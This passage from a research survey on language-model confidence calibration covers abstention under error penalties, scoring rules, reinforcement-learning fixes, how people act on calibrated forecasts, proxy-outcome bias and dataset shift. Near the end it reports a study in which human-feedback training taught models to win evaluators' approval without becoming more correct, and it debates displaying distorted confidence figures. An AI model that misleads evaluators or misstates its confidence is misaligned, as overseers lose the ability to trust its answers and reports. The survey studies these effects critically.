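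The researchers then split the task into three prompts, in which the model answered the question, estimated its confidence and decided whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8 on GPQA, this raised the average score from −3.47 to −1.31 points per question. A single prompt that listed the same steps barely helped. GPT-4o came closest to zero with separate prompts, at −0.05. When the penalty for errors was small, the separate prompts lowered the average score slightly, probably because the models declined to answer questions that were worth a guess.

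In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found a more basic failure in small open models. The study covered 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt gave the model a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and a target. If the probability is 0.8, for example, the model should give the answer when the target is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means switching between answering and abstaining exactly as they should. Because the prompt supplied the probability, poor confidence estimates can't explain the result. The larger models in the gambling test were much better at weighing payoffs, although the most extreme payoffs in that test made the choice obvious.

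### Evidence that confidence guides abstention

Other experiments show that models do use their confidence to some extent. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them. A rise of 0.1 in its earlier confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. But its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 64% to 69%.

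With Gemma, the researchers also manipulated the confidence itself. They compared the model's internal activity on questions where it was more and less confident, and added the difference to its activity on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence, and on 7% under the strongest push towards high confidence. About two-thirds of this effect came from changes in the model's confidence in the options, and most of the rest from changes in how it turned confidence into a choice.

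In a final test, the prompt stated a confidence cutoff between 0% and 100%. Abstention rose with the cutoff, but GPT-4o was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a cutoff of 46%.

These results are compatible with RiskEval, because a model can abstain more on questions where it is less confident and still not respond properly to the stakes. The prompts also differed, since Kumaran and colleagues stated the cutoff directly, while the models in RiskEval had to work it out from the penalty. In a later case study by Kalai and colleagues, which Moon describes, four frontier models abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 all of them scored worse than if they had always abstained.

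The wording of a prompt can matter more than the stakes. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o produced almost no abstention in Gemma at cutoffs below 80%, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one with the most abstention at the 100% cutoff. Moon found that adding a single line, which limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a target of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. A high abstention rate is therefore not evidence that a model follows the stated target.

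Moon also looked for inconsistent choices. A model whose confidence doesn't depend on the target should never decline a question at one target and then answer it at a higher one. In the worst case, a model's choices broke this rule on 40% of the questions. All these studies used single questions with checkable answers, so they don't show how an agent decides whether to continue with a long task.

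### A score for users with different tolerances for risk

The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS; Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) measures how useful a model's stated confidence would be to people who apply their own cutoff when deciding whether to act on an answer. It assumes that these cutoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As in Kalai and colleagues' proposal, a user with cutoff t gains 1 from a right answer and loses t/(1 − t) from a wrong one. BAS can reveal poor confidence estimates, but it can't show whether a model acts on its own confidence, because the model makes no decision.

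If the model states a confidence of s, the users with cutoffs up to s use its answer and the others gain nothing. Averaging over all users gives a score of

- s if the answer is right, and
- s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

The second expression is the integral of −t/(1 − t) from 0 to s. A wrong answer scores −0.19 at a confidence of 0.5, −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99. BAS is the average score over all questions. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s = p, so misstating its confidence can't raise a model's expected score.

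The Brier score gives every user the same total penalty for the two kinds of mistake. BAS instead fixes the gain from a right answer at 1, so a user with a cutoff of 0.99 counts 50 times as much as one with a cutoff of 0.5. A few very confident errors can therefore dominate the score. A wrong answer at a confidence of exactly 1 would score minus infinity, so BAS allows only values below 1. If a model often reports a confidence of 1, its score depends on how the evaluator caps that value.

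Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3. All of them had a BAS above zero on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and below zero on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (0.68 and 0.69), but their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26. More of Llama's wrong answers had a confidence close to 1.

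Scores also depended on how the models were asked for their confidence. When the researchers had five of the models list three candidate answers with probabilities and took the most likely one as the answer, Llama's score on SimpleQA rose to −0.25. The other four models also improved, but all five remained below zero.

Recalibration with isotonic regression on held-out answers raised the scores further:

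| Model on SimpleQA | Accuracy | BAS before | BAS after | BAS of a constant confidence equal to the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Recalibration eliminated large losses, but a model that always abstains also scores zero. The last column, calculated from the formula, shows that the recalibrated confidences were about as useful as stating the model's overall accuracy for every answer. Users could learn from them that most answers were wrong, but got little help in finding the right ones.

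### Training models to follow a stated target

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers can leave a model's confidence poorly calibrated. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared it with supervised training on correct answers, using three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On a test of common-sense questions, the largest model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.168 before training, 0.148 after reinforcement learning and 0.060 after supervised training. Reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy, 84% compared with 81% for supervised training.

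The comparison partly reflects differences in how the models answered. The models trained with reinforcement learning wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option, while the supervised models chose one directly. The written reasoning had usually settled the answer by the time the researchers measured its probability. A version of reinforcement learning that also adjusted the probability of the final choice reduced the ECE by up to nine percentage points.

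A model doesn't learn to abstain just because its confidence estimates get better. One training method, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the confidence cutoff for answering at 0.5, so a user who needs a different cutoff would need a different model. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the goal of a single model that adjusts to any target without retraining.

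Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT) was meant to achieve this by putting a random target in each training prompt and applying the matching penalty, but the target did not affect the trained models' behavior. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces the failure to a step in the training algorithm. The algorithm samples several replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight replies abstain and two are wrong. The wrong replies then get an adjusted reward of −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the division cancels out the size of the penalty. The penalty's size affects the adjusted rewards only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

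He and colleagues removed the division. To stop the largest penalties from dominating training, they also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets. At a target of 0.9, the rewards for right and wrong answers shrink from 1 and −9 to 0.1 and −0.9. The cutoff stays the same because the ratio between the rewards does.

They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and factual knowledge. Raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased average abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with ERT or TruthRL hardly changed their behaviour.

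The new model responds to the target but reaches only 81%, well short of 90%. With a penalty of 9, these averages imply a loss of about 0.46 points per question. If the model had answered as freely as it did at a target of 0.1, the loss would have been about 1.78. Training therefore avoided roughly three-quarters of that loss, but always abstaining would still have scored higher.

Moon's attempt to train OLMo 3 7B shows that such behaviour can be fragile. A version trained on two targets didn't follow other targets consistently, and it stopped abstaining when the prompt contained one extra line. A version trained on four targets answered less as the target rose, but its choices often differed from the rule it was trained on.

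If a model doesn't act on its own confidence, its owner can apply the cutoff outside the model, but the results still depend on how good that confidence is. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, recalibrated the probability it gave to "yes", and had a program compare the result with the target to decide whether to answer. Raising the target therefore never increases the number of questions answered. When the recalibration used labels from the test questions, this method scored higher at a target of 0.5 than the prompt line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain". When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the method scored lower than that prompt line at a target of 0.75.

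## How people use calibrated confidence

Calibration's guarantees apply to a user who relies only on the forecast and takes it at face value. People often do neither. A reviewer may have information about a case that the model lacks, and may give a 90% forecast more or less weight than it deserves.

### People who know more than the model

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people who have only the model's information from people who have more. If a person has nothing to add, a calibrated probability is a sound basis for a decision, and automating it would probably work best. If the person has extra information, following the calibrated probability can make the decision worse. In the extreme case, the model's inputs are unrelated to the disease, so its calibrated forecast is the same for every patient. A doctor who has noticed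 a symptom that settles the diagnosis would do worse by following that forecast.

Usually the person and the model both have useful information, and the person has to combine the two. Suppose a reviewer reads 400 model answers and has either low or high confidence in each before seeing the model's confidence. Accepting a wrong answer carries a loss of 5 and rejecting a right one a loss of 4, so the reviewer should accept an answer when the probability that it is right is above 5/9, or about 0.56. Each row of the table covers 100 answers.

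| Model's confidence | Reviewer's own confidence | Right answers | Loss if accepted | Loss if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Low | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| 0.4 | High | 60 | 200 | 240 |
| 0.6 | Low | 70 | 150 | 280 |
| 0.6 | High | 50 | 250 | 200 |

The model is calibrated, since 80 of the 200 answers it scores at 0.4 are right, as are 120 of the 200 it scores at 0.6. The reviewer's confidence is also informative, because 55% of the answers they feel confident about are right, compared with 45% of the others. But among the answers the reviewer feels confident about, those the model scores higher are less likely to be right.

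The best plan accepts the two middle rows and rejects the others, for a loss of 630. It requires a confident reviewer to accept answers in which the model's confidence is 0.4 and reject those in which it is 0.6. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, think it unlikely that anyone would discover such a rule. They argue that a rational person who accepts an answer would also have accepted it if the model's confidence or their own had been higher. They call a rule with this property monotone. The best monotone rule here rejects only the first row, for a loss of 680. Using only the model's confidence gives a loss of 720, and using only the reviewer's gives 810.

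Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence rises with the chance of the outcome, but every monotone rule is worse than the best rule. This can happen even if the model's confidence is the exact probability given its inputs, because the person's confidence also reflects information that isn't in those inputs.

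They use "rational" more narrowly than usual. A reviewer who had seen the table would be right to follow the non-monotone rule. The result matters for people who have no such table and reasonably assume that a higher score is a better sign.

### Human-aligned confidence

A model's confidence is human-aligned if the outcome never becomes less likely when the model's confidence, the person's confidence or both go up. Let b be the model's confidence and h the person's. Alignment to within a tolerance α requires

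P(Y = 1 | b, h) − P(Y = 1 | b′, h′) ≤ α whenever b ≤ b′ and h ≤ h′.

The full definition also lets the evaluator leave out a small share of cases, up to α/2 at each level of the person's confidence. The maximum alignment error is the largest value of the left side. It is 0.2 in the example because, when the model's confidence is 0.6, 70% of the answers the reviewer doubts are right, compared with only 50% of the answers the reviewer trusts.

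Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that if alignment holds to within α, some monotone rule has an average loss within α × (1.5A + B) of the lowest possible. A is the extra loss from accepting a wrong answer, and B is the extra loss from rejecting a right one. With perfect alignment, some monotone rule therefore has the lowest possible average loss. The bound is loose for larger alignment errors. Here it allows an extra loss of 2.3 per answer, while the actual extra loss is 0.125.

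Multicalibration ensures alignment if each group contains all the cases where the person has the same level of confidence. If, in each group, every confidence the model states is within α/2 of the observed frequency, two combinations of the person's and the model's confidence can be in the wrong order by at most α. The groups don't overlap, so a developer can recalibrate the model separately for each one. With the same bins, halving α takes about four times as much labelled data.

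In the example, this would replace 0.4 and 0.6 with 0.2 and 0.7 when the reviewer's confidence is low, and with 0.6 and 0.5 when it is high. The reviewer could then act on every number as displayed and reach the lowest loss, 630. But the system has to collect the reviewer's confidence before it displays its own.

### Evidence from existing data and a card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first examined existing data from 471 Americans, who made 15,063 judgments in four tasks. The participants dated paintings, recognised cities, detected sarcasm and guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They stated their confidence before and after seeing a model's. The higher the model's confidence, the more they raised their own, regardless of their initial confidence. This supports the assumption that people follow monotone rules.

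The advice improved people's judgments in all four tasks, but assisted people did better than the model alone only in the city task, which also had the smallest alignment errors. The other results fit the theory less well. In the income task, the maximum alignment error was 0.298, yet assisted participants nearly matched the model, with an AUROC of 0.799 against 0.800. In the painting task, the alignment error was only 0.058, but participants' AUROC was 0.820, well below the model's 0.867. The researchers warn that comparing different tasks can't show what better alignment would achieve within one task.

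*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones. They guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and stated their confidence that it was red. After seeing an AI's confidence, they could change their guess. Each participant played 24 rounds, winning a point worth 12 pence for each correct guess and losing one for each wrong guess.

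The researchers calibrated the AI's confidence by pairing piles: for each confidence value, one pile contained more red cards than the value implied and another contained fewer by the same amount. They controlled alignment by choosing which cards participants saw. In one group, they biased the visible cards towards the AI's figure, so participants saw too few reds when the pile had more than the figure implied and too many when it had fewer. At any AI confidence value, these participants therefore tended to be more confident of red when red was less likely. Another group saw cards with the opposite bias, and a third saw unbiased cards.

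| Visible cards | Maximum alignment error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the AI's figure | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Biased away from it | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased towards it, AI's figures multicalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Among the first three groups, the one with the worst alignment had the lowest ECE. Its participants were also the worst at correcting their mistakes. When participants' first guess wasn't the majority colour of the pile, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to choose it in their final guess.

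Some of this difference may come from the cards. When the bias away from the AI's figure hid the majority colour, the AI's confidence was always on the correct side of 50%. When the bias was towards the AI's figure, the confidence could be on the wrong side, confirming the participant's mistake. The best monotone rule would have been almost equally accurate in all the groups, so the theory's limit on monotone rules doesn't explain the gap.

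The fourth group is a cleaner test because only the AI's confidence figures changed. The researchers used data from 302 other participants to recalibrate these figures at each of four levels of human confidence. Compared with the first group, this raised the chance that participants' final guess was the majority colour by about two percentage points, whether or not their first guess had been good. The evidence was strong for rounds that began with a good guess and weak for the rest. To judge what a provider could achieve by changing only the displayed confidence, the two-point gain is a better guide than the 15-point difference.

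### Learning when to rely on a model

Alignment may also make it easier to learn from experience. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, consider a person who makes T decisions with a model's help and sees the outcome each time. Without alignment, the person has to learn the best action for every combination of their own confidence and the model's. With three levels of their own confidence and 100 levels of the model's, that means 300 combinations. With perfect alignment, the person only has to learn one cutoff on the model's confidence for each level of their own, or three cutoffs in total.

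Suppose human confidence has H levels and model confidence has B. Without alignment, no learning method can guarantee total regret below the order of √(H × B × T) over T rounds. With perfect alignment, one method's regret grows no faster than √(H × T × log T), so a finer scale of model confidence no longer slows learning. In tests on data from earlier studies, including the card game, a learning algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that didn't, even when alignment was only partial.

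These tests used algorithms, so they don't establish that people learn this way. The theory also assumes that the person finds out the outcome whichever action they take, which isn't true of the owner of the 1,000 answers.

### Why exaggerated confidence can help

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that people made better decisions when the researchers exaggerated a model's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez offered their theory partly to explain this surprising result. But alignment can't explain it, because alignment depends only on the order of the model's confidences, which the exaggeration didn't change. The effect must come from how people respond to the size of the numbers.

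Vodrahalli and colleagues used the same four kinds of task, with 32 two-way questions in each. Participants moved a pointer along a scale to give an answer and their confidence in it. They then saw the advice as a mark on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The advice was actually the average response of an earlier group of people. It had an ECE of 0.074, so it was roughly calibrated. In the initial data, participants changed their response only about half the time.

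The researchers used these data to train one small neural network to predict whether someone would change their response and another to predict by how much. They then looked for a way of displaying the advice that would lead to the best final answers, using the formula

displayed log-odds = α × original log-odds + β.

If p is the confidence in the recommended option, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). The recommendation itself never changes. If α and β are both 1, a confidence of 60% becomes 80% and 80% becomes 92%. The fitted β was large, so even very uncertain advice appeared fairly confident.

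In a new experiment with 50 Americans per task, accuracy rose more with exaggerated advice than with the original advice in nearly all tasks. The researchers repeated two of the tasks with 50 British participants each. With exaggerated advice, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher on the paintings task and 1.7 points higher on the cities task. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

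The participants had a lot to gain from following the advice, so anything that pushed them towards it was likely to help. The advice was right on about 90% of the paintings and 87% of the cities, while people in the initial data got 64% of the paintings and 71% of the cities right without it. In the researchers' simulations, exaggeration raised accuracy by 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate, but by only 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate.

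Exaggerating a model's confidence also makes its wrong advice more persuasive, so a reviewer who already knows more than the model could do worse with exaggerated advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't test experts or study whether people adjust to exaggerated advice over time.

### Agreement with the model and better decisions

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether calibration by itself changes what people do. They also tried a correction based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. According to this theory, people give a stated probability p the weight

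w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 0.71, an earlier estimate for Americans, people treat a displayed 90% like 79% and a displayed 10% like 17%. The correction reverses this, so the system should display 90% to convey a 79% chance. Nizri and colleagues used an approximate formula that is off by less than one percentage point on average, but in this case it would display 93% instead of 90%.

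In one experiment, 150 people saw the chance of rain on 20 days and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, then saw the model's chance of repayment and could revise the rating. Each participant saw one of five displays: the original probabilities, calibrated ones, either of these with the correction applied, or corrected probabilities followed by random outcomes.

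Calibration reduced the model's ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. It hardly changed the correlation between people's ratings and the displayed probabilities, which was slightly higher than with the original model for rain and slightly lower for loans. Combining calibration with the correction gave the highest correlation in both experiments, and its lead was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with the corrected but uncalibrated loan model. Participants' stated trust differed significantly only for the display with random outcomes. In a 2026 conference version, Nizri and colleagues conclude that "calibration alone was not sufficient".

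Calibration alone did not increase people's agreement with the model, but agreeing more is not the same as making better decisions. In the loan experiment, participants won a bonus of 10 cents for a rating of 5 and 5 cents for a rating of 4 if the borrower repaid, and lost the same amounts if the borrower defaulted. For a loan with a 75% chance of repayment, a rating of 5 earns 5 cents on average and a rating of 4 earns 2.5 cents. The best strategy is therefore to choose 5 when repayment is more likely than default and 1 when it is less likely. Someone whose ratings rose evenly with the probability would agree perfectly with the model by the measure of agreement, but would earn a smaller bonus. The rain experiment did not specify how bad it would be to cancel or get wet, so it has no best decision to compare with people's choices.

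The correction may also have raised the correlation for a statistical reason. It spreads the displayed probabilities further apart, so the same random variation in people's ratings lowers the correlation less. Nizri and colleagues point to the lower correlation in the group that saw corrected probabilities with random outcomes. That result suggests that people stop following probabilities that don't predict outcomes, but the wider spread could still have helped raise the correlation when the outcomes were real.

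Vodrahalli and colleagues measured accuracy, which is closer to decision quality but still an imperfect measure of it. Hullman and colleagues point out that a doctor can choose the most likely diagnosis and still be wrong by chance. The card game avoided this problem by comparing each guess with the majority colour of the pile instead of the colour of the card drawn. Accuracy also ignores how serious each error is.

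### What people learn from a model's confidence

A model's confidence can also affect how people judge later cases on their own. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a preprint, cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments drifted towards the model's average confidence and stayed there. Most participants were already overconfident, and the drift made their calibration worse.

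The preprint's own experiment tested whether a less confident model could have the opposite effect. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. For the first 100 images, they learned the correct answer after each judgment. For the next 100, they saw an AI's prediction after each judgment instead. They then took a final test without feedback or the AI.

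The AI was about 94% accurate for all participants, but each third saw a different display. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than four-fifths of the images. The third group saw only the label, "blast" (the cancerous type) or "non-blast".

Only the group with the original, cautious display became better calibrated. Its squared calibration error, as defined in Murphy's decomposition, fell by 0.020 (95% interval 0.011 to 0.030) to 0.041. The other groups hardly changed. When participants in the cautious group stated a 90% chance of cancer, the true frequency was about two-thirds at the start and about 77% by the final test, so they were still overconfident but much less so.

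The cautious display gave no clear advantage in accuracy. All three groups began at about 70% or just below and improved by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. To check whether participants had learned which cells were hard to classify, the researchers recalibrated everyone's judgments, which cancels out any general change in certainty, and looked for remaining improvements. These were tiny and about the same in every group. People with the cautious display had apparently become less certain in general without learning which cells called for less certainty.

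General caution still has some value for novices like these. The cautious group's average results imply a Brier score of about 0.255 before the AI and 0.223 afterwards. Half the cells were cancerous, so participants could have scored 0.25 by ignoring the images and stating 50% every time, which is slightly better than they did before the AI.

The result concerns judgments people made after the AI was gone, not decisions made with its help. A novice who is right 70% of the time and can consult a 94% accurate model would usually do best to follow it, and a display that understates the model's reliability could discourage that. This may be why exaggeration helped in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments and caution helped here. The experiment covered one task in one session, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts. People's calibration stayed about the same with the recalibrated display,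 so the experiment didn't reproduce the harm Li and colleagues found.

### Whether a display should distort the number

If people misread calibrated numbers, a designer could display different ones to get better results, but that would misreport the model's confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI "can mislead the user" and say that their methods aren't yet suitable for practical use. Later in the paper, though, they argue that such a method could be deployed with an accurate enough model of human behaviour, and they compare the distortion to a nudge.

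The argument for distorting displayed probabilities is that a display is meant to communicate, so its effect on the reader matters more than its literal accuracy. If people misread probabilities the way prospect theory describes, a number adjusted to offset the misreading gives them a more accurate impression than the calibrated one. The argument is reasonable when a display has one kind of reader, whose reactions the designer knows well.

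The case for exaggerating confidence is weaker when readers differ. Suppose the owner of the 1,000 answers receives confidences exaggerated with α and β both equal to 1. Answers that are right 80% of the time now have a stated confidence of 92%, and the owner, who takes the numbers at face value, uses them without review. Each costs 2 on average, compared with 1 for a review. Software that applies a cutoff would make the same mistake. Readers can also change over time. The retailer's ordering team described earlier had learned to correct an uncalibrated forecast, and people who work with exaggerated confidence every day might learn to discount it. They might also discount accurate numbers from other models.

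*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* takes a middle position. It rejects covert misreporting and separates the model's calibrated probability from a signal used for teaching. The probability should stay available, and any altered version should be openly labelled and have a stated purpose. This would protect the owner and the software, which could use the original number. The labelling might also weaken the effect, because people may discount a display they know is exaggerated. None of these experiments tested whether a distorted display still works once people know it is distorted.

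Recalibrating to the person's own confidence also changes the displayed number, but it doesn't raise the same objection. When the confident reviewer in the first example sees 0.5 instead of 0.6, 0.5 is the true frequency for the answers that reviewer feels confident about. The drawback is that this number is accurate only for that reviewer, so a colleague who views the same answer differently would need a different number.

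## When the forecast is calibrated to the wrong outcome or population

A calibration check compares forecasts with recorded outcomes for a particular set of cases. Calibration's guarantees assume that the user cares about the recorded outcome, faces the same kind of cases, and doesn't change the outcome by acting on the forecast. If any of these assumptions fails, the result can mislead the user.

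### Predicting cost instead of need

Many American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used score with records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

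The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year. At any given score, Black and White patients went on to have roughly the same costs, but the Black patients were sicker.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

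Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understates their need. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern, so the pattern wasn't due to differences in how often doctors recorded a diagnosis.

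To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This swap raised the share of Black patients above that cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Multicalibration wouldn't have solved this problem, because the cost predictions were already roughly calibrated within each racial group. Doctors' judgement corrected only a little of it. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen those with the worst predicted health.

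The remedy is to predict an outcome closer to patients' need for care. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same inputs and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
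| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A model that predicts illness is worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that wants to save money. As a compromise, the manufacturer tried a prediction target that combined health and cost. In its national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, and the new target reduced this excess by 84%. Producing such a target takes medical expertise, suitable data and repeated experiments.

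Illness is still only a proxy for benefit. The programme should go to the patients who would benefit most from it, and health systems assume that these are the sickest.

### Answer keys and human approval

For a language model, the recorded outcome is usually whether its answer matches an answer key, and the key can be wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 trivia questions and hand-checked every answer that automatic scoring had marked wrong. In one case, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was right. After they corrected such cases and dropped one disputed question, accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 91.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. Both models also appeared better calibrated. But they didn't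 check for wrong answers that had been marked right, so the corrected figures may be too favourable.

The problem is larger on Humanity's Last Exam, the expert-level test on which models had such large calibration errors. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed only 668 of its 2,500 questions as published, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. The overall gain could explain only part of a 51-point calibration error. Language models also helped to check the questions and suggest repairs, which may have biased the new answer key towards answers that models give, although human experts made the final decisions.

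Even random errors in an answer key make confident models look overconfident. If the key marks 5% of answers the wrong way round, a model that is right 99% of the time appears to be right 94.1% of the time. An owner who recalibrates to this key and reviews every answer below a cutoff of 0.95 will review all of these answers, at a cost of 1 each. That cutoff implies that an error costs 20, so using the answers without review would cost an average of only 0.2 each.

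Errors in marking answers right or wrong can also favour one source of confidence over another. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that random errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5, while errors related to the confidence can change which method ranks best. Long answers have low token probabilities, and some automatic scores based on word overlap also give long answers lower marks. Under these scores, answer length seemed to predict correctness well, but it was among the worst predictors when another language model judged the answers. The model judges agreed best with people on 450 hand-labelled answers, but they cost more to run and may repeat the mistakes of a similar model they are judging.

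Human approval can also diverge from correctness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human feedback raised approval by 9.4% on question answering and 14.3% on programming but barely improved correctness. On programming tasks, evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, even when the researchers had assigned the confidence scores at random.

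Suppose raters approve 900 of 1,000 answers, but only 750 are right. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 matches the approval rate exactly. The owner in the running example would use all the answers, expecting to lose 1,000, but would lose 2,500. Expert checks would reveal the error, but they are expensive and may not settle every case, as with the 689 unresolved questions.

### From test questions to deployed traffic

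A forecast can be calibrated to the right outcome on test questions but miscalibrated on the questions users ask. The earlier model gives every answer a confidence of 0.92, but is right on 99% of routine questions and 64% of legal ones, so it is calibrated when 20% of questions are legal. If that share doubles, overall accuracy falls to 85%, even though accuracy on each kind of question is unchanged. The owner still uses all 1,000 answers and loses 1,500 instead of the predicted 800.

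Changing the model's settings can have a similar effect. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one with a chosen frequency, here 90%. The deployed models used compressed weights and a fixed amount of randomness. On one dataset, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when calibration used those settings, but only 63.9% on average when it used different ones. On another dataset, the figure fell only from 91.2% to 82.7%. An owner who switches to a compressed version of a model therefore needs to repeat the calibration check. More cautious methods brought the frequency back to the target in nearly all cases.

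Recalibration can fail in the same way when the questions change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested several methods on languages and subjects that differed from the calibration data. One method with a low ECE on data similar to the calibration set did worse than unadjusted token probabilities when the mathematics problems changed. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that temperature scaling only partly corrected overconfidence when the questions changed, and that high-confidence answers were still right less often than their stated confidence implied. An owner is most likely to use these answers without review. Both papers tested changes from one benchmark to another, so they don't show how large the errors would be on live traffic.

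If only the overall frequency of the outcome has changed, a simple correction is available. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) illustrates it with a filter for unsafe posts. Let π be the old share of unsafe posts and π′ the new one. Then

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π′/(1 − π′)) − ln(π/(1 − π)).

If the share of unsafe posts rises from 20% to 35%, a forecast of 0.8 becomes 0.90 and a forecast of 0.5 becomes 0.68. The correction assumes that safe and unsafe posts each look the same as they did before.

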